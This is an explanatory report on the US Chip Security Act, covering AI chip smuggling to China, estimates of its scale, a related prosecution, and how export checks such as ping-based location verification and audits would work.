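# The Chip Security Act: the US bill to require location verification for exported AI chips

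## Chip smuggling and the origins of the bill

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would help the government find out when advanced AI chips exported from the United States end up in China or another place where US law forbids them. It would require checks on the chips' location, which could mean on-site audits, written legal statements or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's summary of the House version (CBO, 2026). Exporters would also have to report chips that go astray. As of December 3, 2026, the bill was not law, but congressional leaders were preparing to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. That day, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the NDAA.

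### Export licenses, and what happens after shipment

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, defines the restricted chips by their performance, rules on requests to export them, and investigates violations. A company that wants to ship a restricted chip to a restricted destination must first get a license, which covers a particular item, buyer, and use. For some destinations BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning that an applicant should expect a refusal, while for others it decides case by case.

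US export rules still apply after a chip leaves the country. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and passing it to a new user or use within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. Either can require its own US license, even if no American is involved. For example, a Malaysian firm that lawfully buys a server full of restricted chips breaks US law if it then sells the server to a company in Shenzhen without a license. Diversion is the general term for a chip ending up in an unauthorized place or with an unauthorized user.

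BIS has few ways of detecting diverted chips. It relies largely on exporters to screen their buyers, look for warning signs and report violations, but the exporters often don't know where their chips are either. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, sells mainly to companies that build the chips into servers. Those companies sell the servers on, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. The law gives none of them much reason to investigate later buyers, because criminal penalties apply only to willful violations. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. The paper proposed that BIS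 require a notice whenever a controlled chip crosses a border or changes owner.

BIS can't make up for this with its own staff. According to Grunewald and Fist, one export control officer handled inspections, investigations and outreach for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The agency's 2024 enforcement budget was $55 million for all controlled goods. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made more than twice that in profit from three reported cases. Chinese law and a bilateral agreement also reportedly limit what BIS may investigate inside China.

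### How the chips reach China

Smugglers usually start with a shell company in a third country, most often in East or Southeast Asia. Registering one takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, but investigators may need years to work out what it has been doing. The shell company buys the chips and ships them to China, possibly with a stop or two on the way or under a false description. Chinese sellers have told reporters that servers were relabeled as tea or toys.

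A case that the news site The Information reconstructed from interviews with smugglers, distributors and Nvidia employees shows the method at a larger scale. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the best available, for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian company with a local website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data center. The chips went there first, so that visiting Nvidia staff would find them there, and were moved to China some weeks later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that the order was big enough to trigger a mandatory Nvidia inspection, but such an inspection can establish only where the chips are on the day of the visit.

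Restricted chips also reach China in small shipments. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips within six months, as part of larger contracts with obscure suppliers. A much larger possible case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI draws on, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI acknowledges that possibly none of them went to China.

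### How many chips

The most familiar estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. Grunewald and Fist gave this figure as the median of a distribution running from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI reports the 90 percent range of their model as 20,000 to 800,000.

The number comes from a simulation, not a count of known cases. The simulation covers two smuggling routes. In one, resellers move fairly small volumes through shell companies. In the other, front companies pose as cloud providers and order in bulk. Each route is broken down into factors, such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each one sells in a year, and each factor has a range based on press reports. The simulation draws values from those ranges repeatedly and weights the routes by the paper's judgment of how likely each one is. Much of this rests on what journalists heard from people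 in the trade, who may well exaggerate. A separate check of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for banned hardware, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the paper describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable. If the median is about right, smuggling supplied a tenth of the computing power for AI training that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

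In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that 660,000 "H100-equivalents" had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's AI computing power. It is nearly five times the CNAS figure, but the two are not directly comparable because Epoch AI's estimate covers more than one year and measures computing power, so a newer chip counts as more than one H100. For the number of chips smuggled in 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median is 169,000, which is close to the CNAS estimate. Most of the growth in Epoch AI's total came in 2025, when it estimates that another 280,000 chips were smuggled, around half of them from Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation.

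Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first calculation starts with publicly alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate channels, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for false or overstated claims, and then scales up to account for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of gray-market sellers in China by their sales and gives 700,000. The two estimates overlap, which is mildly encouraging, but they are less reliable than this agreement suggests. Two unproven cases, Megaspeed and the prosecution described below, make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. The assumed detection rate, around a quarter, is based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The gray-market calculation also uses several ranges from Grunewald and Fist, so it isn't an independent check on their work.

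Customs data are more independent. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. Selling the restricted chips is legal within China, so an importer there has less to hide than the exporter does. Trade statistics also differ for innocent reasons, but a $3 billion gap is large. Tens of thousands of chips a year have probably gone to China illegally, and quite possibly several times that. Any more precise estimate depends on guesses about undetected smuggling.

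### The $2.5 billion prosecution

The largest criminal case so far became public on March 19, 2026, when a federal court in New York unsealed an indictment of three men. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro); Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a "fixer". The charges are conspiring to violate export control laws, smuggling, and conspiring to defraud the United States.

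Prosecutors allege that the three used a Southeast Asian company to route servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. The company allegedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. By Epoch AI's reading of the indictment, prosecutors specify only $510 million of servers as having reached China, in April and May 2025, though they also allege that most of what the company ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there. According to *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026), a Washington Examiner editorial in favor of the bill, the alleged concealment included staging dummy servers in a warehouse and using hair dryers to peel labels off and stick them on again.

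Fortune (2026) reported that Supermicro had not been accused of wrongdoing, and the indictment does not name the company. The day after the indictment was unsealed, Liaw was out on bail, Sun was in custody awaiting a hearing, and Chang was still at large, according to Scannell of CNN. The allegations remained unproven as of April 21, 2026, the date of *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). On March 25, the Justice Department announced a second case, accusing two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send $170 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips to China.

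### The current rules

The US both loosened and tightened its limits on chip exports in 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, and *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that it could allow as many as a million of them. On November 19, an interim rule took effect that tightened sales to third-party data centers abroad. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it has "knowledge" that the center will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in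 Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is roughly 760 H100s, converted from the units given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion there, with an exception for US-headquartered companies if the exporter meets reporting requirements. It also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that the government never enforced. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

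This brings the most common transit countries under licensing. It also restricts Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad, which never involved smuggling. But it does little to solve the older problem of checking where chips are after export. A license can authorize a chip's export to Malaysia, but BIS still has to find out by other means whether the chip is there a year later.

### The sponsors and their reasons

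Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate bill, S. 1705, on May 8, 2025. The official text lists no cosponsors (U.S. Congress, 2025). The House bill, H.R. 3447, followed on May 15, backed by four Republicans and four Democrats (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was co-lead. The other Republicans were John Moolenaar of Michigan, chair of the House select committee on China; Rick Crawford of Arkansas, chair of the Intelligence Committee; and Darin LaHood of Illinois. The other Democrats were Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the select committee's senior Democrat; Ted Lieu of California; and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey.

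More members joined later. By March 2026, Cotton's bill had eight Senate cosponsors, five Republicans and three Democrats, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. In a release after a smuggling case, the House Select Committee on China counted 30 cosponsors for the House bill, and BillTrack50's March 2026 list includes at least 12 Republicans and ten Democrats.

Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) noted that the bill was introduced just after the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without announcing a replacement, and in the same week that President Trump toured the Middle East announcing deals to send AI chips there. Many more chips were about to go abroad, with fewer rules about where they could go. Huizenga said the country needed safeguards against circumvention of the export controls to keep its technological lead. Foster,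 a physicist who had designed chips, argued that the technical means for such safeguards already existed.

Senator Tom Cotton also made an argument aimed at people who want to sell more chips. In his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025), he said that with better security, the United States could "expand access to U.S. technology without compromising our national security." For example, if the United States restricts sales to Malaysia because chips leave it for China, reliable proof that the chips have stayed would remove much of the reason for the restriction. The bill as introduced directs the Commerce Department to recommend, once a year for three years, ways to make export controls more flexible. But it doesn't promise any loosening, and a future administration could ignore the recommendations.

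BIS may not have to wait for Congress, although a statute would require it to act. A month after the bill's introduction, Grunewald and Fist recommended that chip designers build in software for verifying location. They argued that BIS could encourage this through the existing licensing process by making foreign owners prove periodically that their chips are not in China before they may import more.

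## What the bill requires of exporters and the Commerce Department

The Chip Security Act would mainly order the Secretary of Commerce to write rules. Companies would have new duties only once those rules took effect, so the bill's deadlines apply to Commerce, which could act sooner. The duties changed considerably between the introduced text, which Huizenga submitted in May 2025, and the committee text, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Two drafts from the summer of 2025 show some of the intermediate changes, and Huizenga proposed a further revision in June 2026.

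The table gives the latest date for each step if the president signs the bill on December 31, 2026. An earlier signature would make each date earlier by the same number of days.

| Step | Introduced text (May 2025) | Committee text (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on exported chips | Location verification, by June 29, 2027 | Reliable checks for illegal diversion, by December 31, 2027 |
| Reports to BIS | License holders report credible signs of diversion or tampering, by June 29, 2027 | A rule on reporting failed checks and tampering, by December 31, 2027 |
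| Study of further safeguards | By December 31, 2027 | By December 31, 2028 |
| Further safeguards on chips | Compulsory if Commerce finds any appropriate, by December 31, 2029 | Optional, by December 31, 2030 |
| Record of chip locations and users | Optional, no deadline | Optional, no deadline |

### Which chips count

The bill as introduced defines a "covered integrated circuit product" by category numbers on the US export control list. Categories 3A090 and 3A001.z cover chips, while 4A090 and 4A003.z cover computers and similar products. The ".z" marks items that BIS lists under another heading but that also reach the performance of the restricted AI chips. The definition also includes successor and substantially similar categories, so renumbering a category wouldn't exempt its chips. Because the definition includes whole computers, it covers servers that other companies build around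 Nvidia's chips.

Later versions narrowed this definition. In July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) let Commerce limit the definition to products marketed for AI data centers. Huizenga's June 2026 revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), excludes anything not designed or marketed for data centers, along with ordinary central processors and the chips that direct traffic in computer networks. A powerful gaming card would therefore not be covered. The revision also adds 5A002.z, a category for products with encryption functions.

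### Checking for diversion

The introduced text gives Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before anyone exports it, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. If a US server maker had a license to send servers with 1,000 restricted chips to a data center in Malaysia and shipped them in September 2027, the rule would already be in force, and the chips would need working location verification before they left. The text lets Commerce choose the technique, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical device.

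The committee text gives Commerce a year, so the same servers could leave in September 2027 without any check. It also changes what Commerce must require. By the end of that year, exported chips need a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post by a writer with no legal background, quotes this wording. On-site audits would qualify, and so would ping-based location verification, which times a chip's reply to a server at a known place to work out the farthest away the chip could be. Commerce chooses among these and other options, so it could carry out the law without requiring location software on any chip.

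The list of options goes back to the July 2025 draft, which has four entries:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic written statements by a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary that it can account for all the chips, if it keeps continuous and secure control of them;
- ping-based location verification, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms that Commerce finds can verify location with significant confidence.

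The July draft also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which fits an audit better. But it still required location verification, as did the August version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). The committee text instead requires a way to tell whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The June 2026 revision defines such a destination as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names.

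If a data center in Malaysia moved its servers to Thailand without the necessary US license, a location check would show that they were in the wrong place. A narrower check, designed only to establish that the servers weren't in China, could miss the move. The committee text adds that verification need be reliable only "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives Commerce some room to accept imperfect methods.

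Both versions limit the main duty to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, so Commerce could not use that duty to require methods invented later. Chips already abroad are another gap. Under the introduced text, a server that reached Malaysia before the rule took effect would need location verification only when its owner sold it or sent it on, and a smuggler would be unlikely to install it then. The committee text is less clear about these chips.

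### Periodic audits

Rehman objects that the committee text lists "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise ones. An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating objects out of the data center before they arrive. Rehman compares this with nuclear inspections, which include both scheduled and short-notice visits.

The comparison with nuclear cheating is only partly right, because a chip smuggler has to show inspectors the chips rather than hide something from them. Once the 1,000 chips have gone from Malaysia to China, the data center no longer has them to show, and bringing them back for each audit would be expensive and risky. In the Malaysian case reconstructed by The Information, even a scheduled second visit might have exposed the scheme.

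But advance notice gives a smuggler time to fill the racks with something else, such as the dummy servers alleged in the $2.5 billion case. An auditor who only counts boxes and reads labels could miss this even on a surprise visit, though the smuggler would have less time to prepare. Switching the servers on and checking the identity of the chips inside would help more than making the visit a surprise.

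The word "periodic" does not prevent Commerce from requiring any of this. An audit that a smuggler can easily fool arguably isn't "reliable verification", so Commerce would have good grounds to demand unannounced visits. But Rehman is right that the definition doesn't oblige it to.

It is also unclear who would carry out the audits, since BIS has so few officers in the region. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for the committee text, the Congressional Budget Office estimates that implementing the bill would take ten more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total through 2031, if Congress appropriates the money. Their work would be writing regulations, processing license applications, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. The estimate doesn't list audits, so exporters or outside firms would probably have to do most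 of them.

### Reporting missing chips

Under the introduced text, anyone with a license or other authorization to export, reexport or transfer covered chips must promptly tell BIS about credible information that a chip is somewhere other than the location on the license application, that another user has it, or that someone has tampered with it or tried to. Faking a chip's location counts as tampering. Commerce has 180 days to put this requirement in place.

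If a repair shop in Shenzhen asked the server maker for help with one of the Malaysian servers, the company would have to report it. Its duty would be less clear if some of the chips only stopped responding to location checks, because a network fault could be the cause and the bill as introduced doesn't require the company to investigate.

The committee text substantially improves on the introduced text by making failed checks reportable. Within a year, Commerce must issue a final rule under which BIS must be notified whenever a chip security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern. Evidence of tampering or attempted tampering must also be reported. If an auditor could find only 900 of the 1,000 chips in Malaysia, BIS would be told about the missing 100 even if nobody knew where they were.

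The rule must allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism before a report is due, and Commerce would decide how long that is. Some grace period is necessary, because data centers unplug servers and lose network connections for innocent reasons, and BIS could not investigate thousands of false alarms. But smugglers can move a shipment within weeks, so a long period would give them time to move the chips before a report is due.

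The change could also leave some unauthorized transfers unreported. The introduced text requires a report when a chip reaches an unauthorized user, even one in the same country. The committee text's reporting rule covers chips that may have reached a destination of concern. If the Malaysian data center sold the servers to another Malaysian company without permission, and later checks still placed them in Malaysia, the committee's rule might not require a report. The sale could still break existing export rules.

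### The study of further safeguards

The introduced text gives Commerce a year to study what other security features chips should have. The study must cover ways to stop people from tampering with or disabling the chips, and "workload verification", which means checking what kind of computing a chip has been doing. It could show whether a customer who claimed to be running a website was training a large AI model. Commerce must also study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, which could mean making them run slowly or not at all.

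For each method, Commerce must estimate the costs and benefits, including any loss of performance and any new vulnerabilities. It must also estimate the cost of defeating the method on a large scale. In the case The Information reported, the buyer was willing to pay about $50,000 per chip. A safeguard that a smuggler could remove for $500 per chip would make little difference to such a sale.

The July 2025 draft dropped workload verification and changes to chip function from the required topics, and the June 2026 revision also omits them. Commerce could still examine them, because both versions keep a general item for other methods of preventing unauthorized use. The July draft also provides that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require kill switches (which disable a chip remotely), geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location verification built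 into hardware. These provisions don't forbid such measures.

The July draft extended the study's deadline to two years but left the report to Congress on the study due after one year. The August draft has the same mismatch. Both drafts would also require Commerce to develop incentives, such as faster license processing, for companies to adopt better safeguards.

The versions of the bill differ more on what happens after the study. Under the introduced text, if Commerce decides that further mechanisms are appropriate, it "shall" require them within two years of finishing the study. The August draft kept "shall", but the committee text changed it to "may". Commerce could have avoided the original duty by finding no further mechanisms appropriate, but it would have had to defend that finding in a report to Congress. Under the committee text, it could find a mechanism appropriate and still not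 require it.

Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after enactment, allowing two years for the study and two for acting on it. They might never become compulsory, because the bill says "may" and so permits action by the deadline without requiring it. Any requirement would also apply at the time of export, so a data center could keep using its older servers without upgrading them.

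### The record and the annual reports

Both versions let Commerce keep a record of covered chips abroad, with the location and current user of each. The introduced text also lets Commerce verify a chip's location and ownership itself and require license holders to supply information for the record. Keeping the record is optional, and there is no deadline. The drafters seem to have been unsure about this part, because the August 2025 draft contains a bracketed query: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

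Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, to catch smugglers now and to help verify a future AI treaty. The enforcement case is strong, because without a central record BIS might see that a data center had passed its audit but not that another company had reported the same chips at a different site. A complete list of where the world's best AI chips are would be commercially sensitive and a target for spies. Commerce would need to protect it well, but that is a smaller problem than not knowing where the chips are.

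The committee text would also require companies that don't need a license, but are involved in making, selling or transferring advanced AI chips, to give Commerce information on request, according to the Congressional Budget Office. This would help BIS trace servers that have been resold several times. The budget office expects companies to have the information readily available and to spend less than $214 million a year complying, which is the threshold at which federal law treats a private-sector mandate as expensive. It may be too optimistic about availability, since some sellers currently know little about later buyers.

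The introduced text also requires Commerce to report to Congress on new chip security mechanisms by the end of 2028 and in each of the following three years. Commerce must consider whether the new mechanisms should replace any it already requires. The reports would also include its recommendations on more flexible export controls.

### The June 2026 revision

Huizenga wrote the June 2026 revision as an amendment to the House version of the annual defense bill. It keeps the one-year deadline for the main duty but requires Commerce to do another study first. Commerce would start the study on the day of enactment and have 210 days to recommend a set of mechanisms to Congress. The mechanisms would have to be effective, technically feasible and cost-effective, and preserve US technology leadership. If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the recommendations would be due by July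 29, 2027, proposed rules by September 27 and final rules by the end of that year.

The main duty then applies only as far as it is consistent with those recommendations. This gives Commerce considerable influence over its own obligations, because modest recommendations would lead to a modest rule. Commerce could also vary the mechanisms by region and company, which would concentrate effort where diversion is more likely. For example, it might accept a written statement from a large American cloud company in Malaysia but require ping-based checks from a new reseller nearby.

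Under the revision, the final rule "may include" a requirement to report failed checks and tampering, whereas under the committee text it must include one. Commerce could therefore require checks without requiring anyone to tell BIS when they fail, which would make the checks much less useful.

The bill would also let Commerce waive its requirements. In the 2025 drafts, Commerce first had to extend US export controls to competing foreign-made chips and find that this hadn't solved the problem. Under the June revision, it must find that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export control powers haven't dealt adequately with foreign competition. It must also give Congress 30 days' notice, up from seven in the drafts, with a detailed quantitative analysis.

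In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a package of changes to the Senate's defense bill would include the Chip Security Act. As of December 3, the final defense bill could still follow the committee text, the June revision or a new compromise. Whether it makes reporting compulsory will be one of the first things to check.

### How much time is needed

Rehman wants Commerce to move much faster than the committee text requires, because AI could become very dangerous before the deadlines arrive. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 works out to about 140,000 smuggled chips every six months. If smuggling continued at that rate, the extra half-year allowed for the main duty would affect at most roughly that many chips. The real effect would be smaller, because early checks would miss some smuggling and might not apply to chips already abroad.

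There is a reasonable case for giving companies time. Under the bill as introduced, an exporter without a working location check after 180 days would have to stop shipping covered chips, even to honest customers. Commerce would have to choose a technique, hear from the affected companies and write the rule within the same 180 days, and the companies would then need to install the technique. Some countries also have laws on where data can go, which could complicate checks on data centers there. If Commerce hurried, it might choose a method that smugglers quickly learned to defeat.

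But the main duty covers only techniques that already exist when the bill becomes law, so nobody needs the year to invent one. Nvidia privately told Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarized by Newsroom America. This weakens the argument that the requirements are impractical, though it doesn't prove that every server maker could be ready within 180 days. BIS can also move quickly. Its November 2026 rule on foreign data centers took effect two months before the comment period ended.

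A year is therefore defensible for ping-based checks on many companies' products, but audits and written statements don't seem to need that long. Commerce could require those within a few months and add ping-based checks later. The committee text would allow this, but it sets the same one-year deadline for every method.

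## How a chip's location can be checked, and how reliably

Commerce could accept several kinds of check under the bill, and ping-based location verification is the least familiar of them.

### How ping-based checks work

The check involves the chip and a server at a known place, which engineers call a landmark.

1. The server sends the chip a new random number, the challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key built into it and sends the signature back.
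3. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature came from that chip's key.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass the check by recording an old reply and sending it again. The signature prevents another computer from answering for the chip, as long as the key stays secret. Advanced AI chips can already prove their identity this way, using a feature called attestation.

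The distance calculation is short:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km away, dividing by two because the message travels both ways. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 300 km from Singapore, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there through fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even a signal moving at the speed of light in empty space, about 300 km per millisecond, would only raise the limit to 750 km.

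Real replies take longer than the physical minimum because cables don't run in straight lines, routers need time to pass messages on, and the chip needs time to sign. An operator could also delay a reply on purpose. These delays make a chip look farther away than it is, but they can't make a reply arrive sooner than the minimum.

A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away. A chip in Kuala Lumpur that takes 40 milliseconds to reply may be behind a congested connection. One that doesn't reply may be broken, unplugged, or in a data center that its owner keeps off the internet. The server can repeat the check and keep the fastest result, since one fast reply is enough for the chip to pass.

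Ping-based checks help find smuggled chips only indirectly, by ruling out chips that are where they should be and leaving BIS with a shorter list of chips whose locations are unconfirmed. In the Malaysian case that The Information reconstructed, the chips sat in a rented data center for some weeks before going to China. With regular checks, they would probably have responded from Malaysia and then stopped responding, which would have been a good reason to send an inspector.

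The method is precise enough to tell countries apart in most cases. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which is too coarse to reliably separate two neighboring data centers. Locations near a border are also harder to verify. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would have to reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule China out. A ping also can't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company renting servers in Malaysia would pass every time. That kind of use falls under the November rule on remote access.

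### How smugglers could weaken the limit

A 5-millisecond reply leaves little room for cheating. The difficulty comes when the server has to tolerate slower replies from honest chips. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, calculate how much this costs. The verifier sets a cutoff above the slowest normal reply, and a smuggler can use the gap between the cutoff and the fastest normal reply:

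distance a smuggler can hide = signal speed × (cutoff − fastest normal reply) ÷ 2

If a chip at its declared location can respond in as little as 3 milliseconds, each millisecond the cutoff allows beyond that would let a smuggler move the chip about 100 km without detection. A 5-millisecond cutoff would allow 200 km, and a 30-millisecond cutoff would allow 2,700 km, just enough to reach Shenzhen.

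Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that unusually fast connections could help a smuggler make a chip seem to be somewhere else. The distance formula still holds for such connections, but a smuggler could use them to exploit a generous cutoff for reply times or a location estimate that assumes ordinary internet speeds. They recommend placing many servers close to high-risk places, which would let BIS require faster replies, and creating a central registry that ties each chip to a location.

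Rajaraman and colleagues propose a more ambitious fix: putting a 5G radio inside the chip's own package so that replies bypass the data center's computers. In their simulations, this cut the timing slack from about 39 milliseconds on ordinary 5G to 2.6 milliseconds, equivalent to a drop from roughly 3,900 km to 260 km. Because the method would need new hardware, it has little bearing on a rule that covers only techniques already feasible when the bill becomes law.

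They set the cutoff so that one honest reply in 1,000 fails. If BIS checked 100,000 chips once a day, about 100 honest replies would fail each day. They would therefore flag a chip only after nine failures in its last 1,000 checks, which cuts the chance of a false alarm to about one in a million over that period. But this calculation assumes that failures are independent, and one network fault can stop every chip in a building from replying.

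Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* points out that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key. Another machine could then answer location checks in the chip's place. The paper proposes recognizing each chip by its physical peculiarities instead, a method that re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. An attacker could also take over one of the landmark servers and falsify its measurements.

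The Foundation for American Innovation's paper *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, acknowledges that software checks are easier to fool than purpose-built hardware. It argues that they would still deter smuggling for large data centers, because the smuggler would have to disguise thousands of chips. This argument is persuasive for stolen keys, which take work on every chip, but less so for network tricks, because a single connection can serve a whole building.

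### Inspections and company statements

The three main options have different gaps.

| | Ping-based check | On-site inspection | Company statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every chip that is installed, online and running the software | Usually a sample of chips at selected sites, including offline ones | Every chip the company lists |
| Cost | Low per chip once the servers are running | High, because of staff and travel | Low if the company already keeps good inventories |
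| Speed | Almost immediate, and easy to repeat | Slow to arrange, with no information between visits | As often as Commerce requires a statement |
| Main weakness | Blind during shipping and storage | Decoys and impostors | Depends on the company's honesty and records |

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 chips in a Malaysian data center have been removed. If inspectors pick 20 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have about an 88 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only ten chips have been removed, the chance falls to 18 percent. Sampling is therefore more likely to detect smugglers who empty a building than an employee who sells a few chips.

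Inspectors need to know which chips should be on site. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's licensing and export records show what companies have shipped over time, not what is on site now. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs either.

The inspectors also have to recognize fake equipment and impostors. In the $2.5 billion case, prosecutors allege that dummy servers were used and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet, test that the equipment works and look for tampered labels. A stronger check is to switch a chip on and have it sign a challenge, since a dummy has no key to sign with.

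Written statements are about as reliable as the company that signs them. A shell company in Malaysia lacks the inventory systems and lawyers of a large American cloud provider, and has little to lose by lying to the government. The July 2025 draft therefore sensibly limits this option to US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries.

### Two assessments of the options

In a paper first published in August 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that the government or companies could put in place within about a year. Six concern location, and three of those get a "high" rating for effectiveness: on-site inspections, ping-based checks and random return requests. Video inspections get "medium", partly because AI can now fake a live video feed. Tracing export documents gets "low", because smugglers can forge them.

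One simple way to check a chip's location is to request its return at random. BIS would pick a chip by serial number and give its owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips were in China would struggle to meet the deadline. Honest owners could meet it, because they already replace faulty chips. At one American supercomputing center, about nine in every 2,000 chips needed replacing each year.

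CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published around the same time, is stricter. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its authors, explained the findings in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with Tavenner. CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, which resemble the return requests, failed on security, probably because an owner could move a serial number to another chip or send a replica, a problem Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. Embassy staff could detect many such fakes by testing the chip, so CSET's objection doesn't seem to rule the method out, but it does make the method less simple than it first appears.

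CSET also ruled out satellite positioning. This fits the view in an earlier IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, that timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Inspections did not detect more chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. Feldgoise nevertheless said that ping-based checks have "serious limitations", and CSET recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

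The result is impressively consistent across the scenarios, but they all come from one model, and nobody yet knows how hard smugglers would work to defeat the checks. The cost advantage is easier to believe. Drawing on the earlier IAPS report, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the servers would cost at most $12.50 per chip per year.

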